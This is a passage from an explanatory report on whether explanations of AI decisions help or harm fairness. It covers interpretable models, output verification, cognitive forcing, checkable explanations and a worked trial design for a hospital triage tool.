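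The theory is most convincing for a loan officer who would otherwise turn women away, because a lender can't safely give "sex" as a reason in a letter. It is much weaker for a model that has learned to use length of residence, because the lender can give that reason without embarrassment. The experiment with women's colleges suggests that readers may not object either.

The 2026 rule gives researchers a chance to measure how much the notices achieve by themselves. Lenders in every state must still send them, but for car loans and credit cards the effects test now applies mainly in states with their own laws. If the gap in approval rates between groups widens more in the other states, that would be evidence that accurate notices alone aren't enough to limit it. Researchers would first need to know applicants' race and sex, which lenders often don't record for these loans.

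## How can an explanation be matched to its user, and does that reduce harm?

Matching an explanation to its user's task can reduce errors. In a 2026 experiment, students who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% of law-school test questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. Similar explanations didn't help with visual puzzles. Neither experiment compared social groups, so it is only an inference that a better match would make treatment more equal.

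Institutions can also change the model, test its outputs, or change how people see its advice. Each remedy addresses a different fault.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model that people can read | Explanations that misdescribe the model | As accurate as complicated models on some credit and reoffending data | Expert time to build it |
| Test outputs and rely less on explanations | Wrong outputs, including extra errors for one group | Audits have exposed unequal errors in medicine and criminal justice | The person affected gets no reasons |
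| Make people think before they see the advice | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance in one experiment, no benefit in another | Time and annoyance |
| Give explanations or sources that people can check | Explanations that users can't judge | Large gains on one task, none on another | Separate tests for each task |

### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it turns inputs into an output. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use such models for serious decisions instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards.

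One of Rudin's example models has only three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for any defendant with more than three earlier offences. Its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS, and a defendant could check its result by hand.

Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin calculated that if 1% of answers are wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, but this assumes that a score depends on over 130 answers. The figure would be about 23% for the violence score, which uses at most 26 inputs, and 3% for a rule with three inputs.

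The evidence from credit is similar. In 2018, FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a complicated model of credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faults in the data that the team could correct.

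Rudin suggests that this is because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input, compete well with neural networks on tables of data but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complex combinations of inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them on tasks that sort cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "will default". A lender would therefore have to try several methods on its own data.

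Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone deploying a black box must first prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. A milder proposal would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would cost much less, and regulators could still see how much accuracy the black box adds. Under any of these rules, the comparison should cover each group separately, since two models with equal overall accuracy can be wrong about different people.

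The main costs are skilled analysts' time and lost profit for the seller, who can't easily charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

A readable model can still be biased. A parole score from 1928 gave people extra risk points for being a "recent immigrant", and anyone who used it could see this. Other biases are harder to see. The care-management algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness would have been just as unfair to Black patients if its users could have read all its weights.

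Even professionals can also misinterpret a readable model. Additive models come with a graph for each input or pair of inputs, but Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that these graphs can be too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check. Koike restricted the graphs to simple shapes and got accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that transparency can make people worse at noticing a model's errors.

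Laypeople can misread even an exact rule. Someone who sees "loan longer than 36 months: minus 20 points" may ask for a shorter loan, although it would be harder to repay.

### Should institutions verify outputs instead?

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify an AI system's outputs and that institutions stop relying on post hoc explanations to earn people's trust. They compare such systems to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests showed it was effective. Experts in each field would write standard tests, certify systems that pass and keep records of how accurate the systems are in use. Patients would rely on the outputs because they trust the professionals who checked them.

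Such tests can reveal faults that explanations don't, such as the chest X-ray models' unequal false-alarm rates. Developers could still use SHAP and similar methods to look for faults in their models.

Asking an expert to check each output is very different from testing a system in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the opposite error, in which physicians frequently reject correct suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

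Advance testing also works less well for loans and parole than for diagnosis. A later scan may show whether a patient had pneumonia, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't directly count its mistaken refusals.

The most serious objection comes from the people affected by decisions, because a refused applicant still can't know from a system's certified accuracy of 95% whether their own refusal was an error. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, needed to know what had gone into his own score, and a certificate for COMPAS would not have shown this. Afroogh and colleagues themselves say that one aim of explanations is to help people contest incorrect decisions.

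They also acknowledge that relying on experts could create bottlenecks, give professional gatekeepers too much power and open a new divide between people who have access to certified experts and those who don't. That divide could easily follow income. Verification is therefore a good basis for a hospital's decision to buy a system, but it can't replace the reasons owed to someone the system has turned down.

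### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people use explanations better when the system's design pushes them to think. They analysed results from 199 US crowd workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time, with figures for how much each replacement would improve the meal.

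Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing. The table shows how well people identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
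| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think ("cognitive forcing") more than tripled how often they were right when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people without AI. It didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately, so they seem to have rejected some good advice too.

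Buçinca and colleagues also compared how cognitive forcing affected people with high and low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers conclude that the method may widen the gap between the two groups.

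The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Both groups improved significantly at identifying the ingredient alone, by 21 and 17 points. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ. Need for cognition is a personality trait, so the result also provides no direct evidence about race or sex.

Participants disliked the designs that helped them most. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with systems they trusted less and found more difficult. A hospital that adopts such a design is likely to get complaints from busy staff, some of whom may look for ways around it.

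Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the few methods with a positive effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the experiments on skin disease, showing the AI's advice second also did not significantly change final accuracy.

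### Explanations that people can check

An explanation may help most when checking it is easier than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true.

The law-school test results fit this pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) split 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard logic questions. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong.

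| What students saw with the answer | Overall accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students given the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. This is good evidence against rejecting explanations altogether, though they still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

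The explanations probably worked because each one set out an argument that students could compare with the question. The students didn't need to know how the model had reached its answer, so an explanation could be useful without being faithful to the model.

A refused loan applicant can check whether their income is correct but can't tell from the refusal letter whether the model used it. Even a checkable explanation can fail, as the citations shown to dermatology physicians sometimes did.

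Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles that ask people to find the missing picture in a pattern. In an experiment with 100 students, those who saw answers and explanations from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only answers, half of which came from a different model. Students who saw explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant. In a smaller study with 27 students, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. If so, text may also be a poor way to explain an X-ray.

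Another option is to show people the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Everyone could open two source documents. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation.

Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. But 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People therefore seem to check less when they are given an explanation, though this did no measurable harm here.

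The study can't show that access to evidence reduces over-reliance, because every group had that access, but it suggests that evidence should be easy to reach. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

### A test plan for a hospital triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool in its emergency department to score how urgently each patient needs a doctor. To decide whether to show an explanation with the score, the hospital should first list who would receive the explanation and what they would do with it.

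| Recipient | Decision | Explanation to test |
|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | How soon should this patient see a doctor? | The three inputs that raised or lowered the score most |
| Patient | Is anything wrong or missing? | The symptoms and history on record, in the patient's language |
| Hospital safety team | Should we keep using the tool? | Error rates for each patient group |

The hospital first measures the faithfulness of the nurse's explanations separately by sex, race, age and language, using a fidelity-gap measure it chose in advance. If the explanations are much less faithful for one group, the hospital should fix this before it tests them on staff.

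Next, the hospital runs an experiment in which its own nurses judge past cases whose correct priority is now known. It randomly assigns each nurse to work without the tool, with the score alone, or with the score and explanation. The cases have to include plenty of the tool's real mistakes, because an accurate tool makes too few for a random sample to show how nurses respond to them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a useful example because it measured both accuracy and over-reliance on wrong suggestions. When the hospital calculates overall accuracy, it must weight the results to match how often the tool is wrong in practice.

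Junior nurses should take part as well as senior ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* observes that inexperienced doctors gain most from correct AI advice and are most easily misled by wrong advice.

Patients need a separate test. The hospital could leave a symptom out of some volunteers' records, count how many notice the omission, and compare people who read the list in English with people who read a translation.

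The hospital then compares the nurses' results by patient group. Suppose the tool is right for 90% of English-speaking patients but only 60% of those who need an interpreter, because their recorded symptoms are less complete. With the score alone, nurses choose the right priority 90% of the time when the tool is right and 50% when it is wrong. The explanation makes them follow the tool more closely, which changes these figures to 95% and 30%. For 10,000 patients, the results would be:

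| Patients | Number | Right priority, score alone | Right priority, with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,000 | 6,880 (86.0%) | 7,080 (88.5%) | +200 |
| Need an interpreter | 2,000 | 1,480 (74.0%) | 1,380 (69.0%) | −100 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,360 (83.6%) | 8,460 (84.6%) | +100 |

On average, the explanation improves accuracy by one percentage point. Yet 100 fewer patients who need an interpreter get the right priority, and they were already the worse-served group. The nurses respond to the explanation in the same way for everyone. The loss arises because they follow the tool more closely and it is wrong more often about these patients. If the tool is right with probability $p$ for a group, the explanation changes accuracy for that group by

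$$5p - 20(1-p) = 25p - 20$$

percentage points, so it does harm wherever the tool is right less than 80% of the time.

A small trial could easily miss a fall from 74% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 1,300 decisions about patients with interpreters in each arm, and more if each nurse judges many cases. These patients should therefore make up a larger share of the trial than of the population. The hospital should also count missed emergencies separately, since sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room is much worse than seeing one with a sprained ankle too soon.

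Before anyone sees the results, the hospital sets a threshold for withdrawing the explanation, such as a statistically significant rise in missed emergencies of more than two percentage points in any group. If the results are too uncertain to rule out a rise that large, the trial continues. The hospital should keep checking after launch, because staff may use the tool differently as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design studies of this kind.

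Withdrawing the explanation may not be enough. If nurses without the tool choose the right priority for 78% of patients who need an interpreter, then even showing nurses the score alone leads to worse decisions about these patients. The hospital could then stop using the tool for everyone until it has fixed the problem, perhaps by bringing in interpreters before nurses record the symptoms. If that made the tool right for 85% of these patients, and nurses responded to it as before, the explanation would raise accuracy for them by 1.25 points instead of lowering it by 5.
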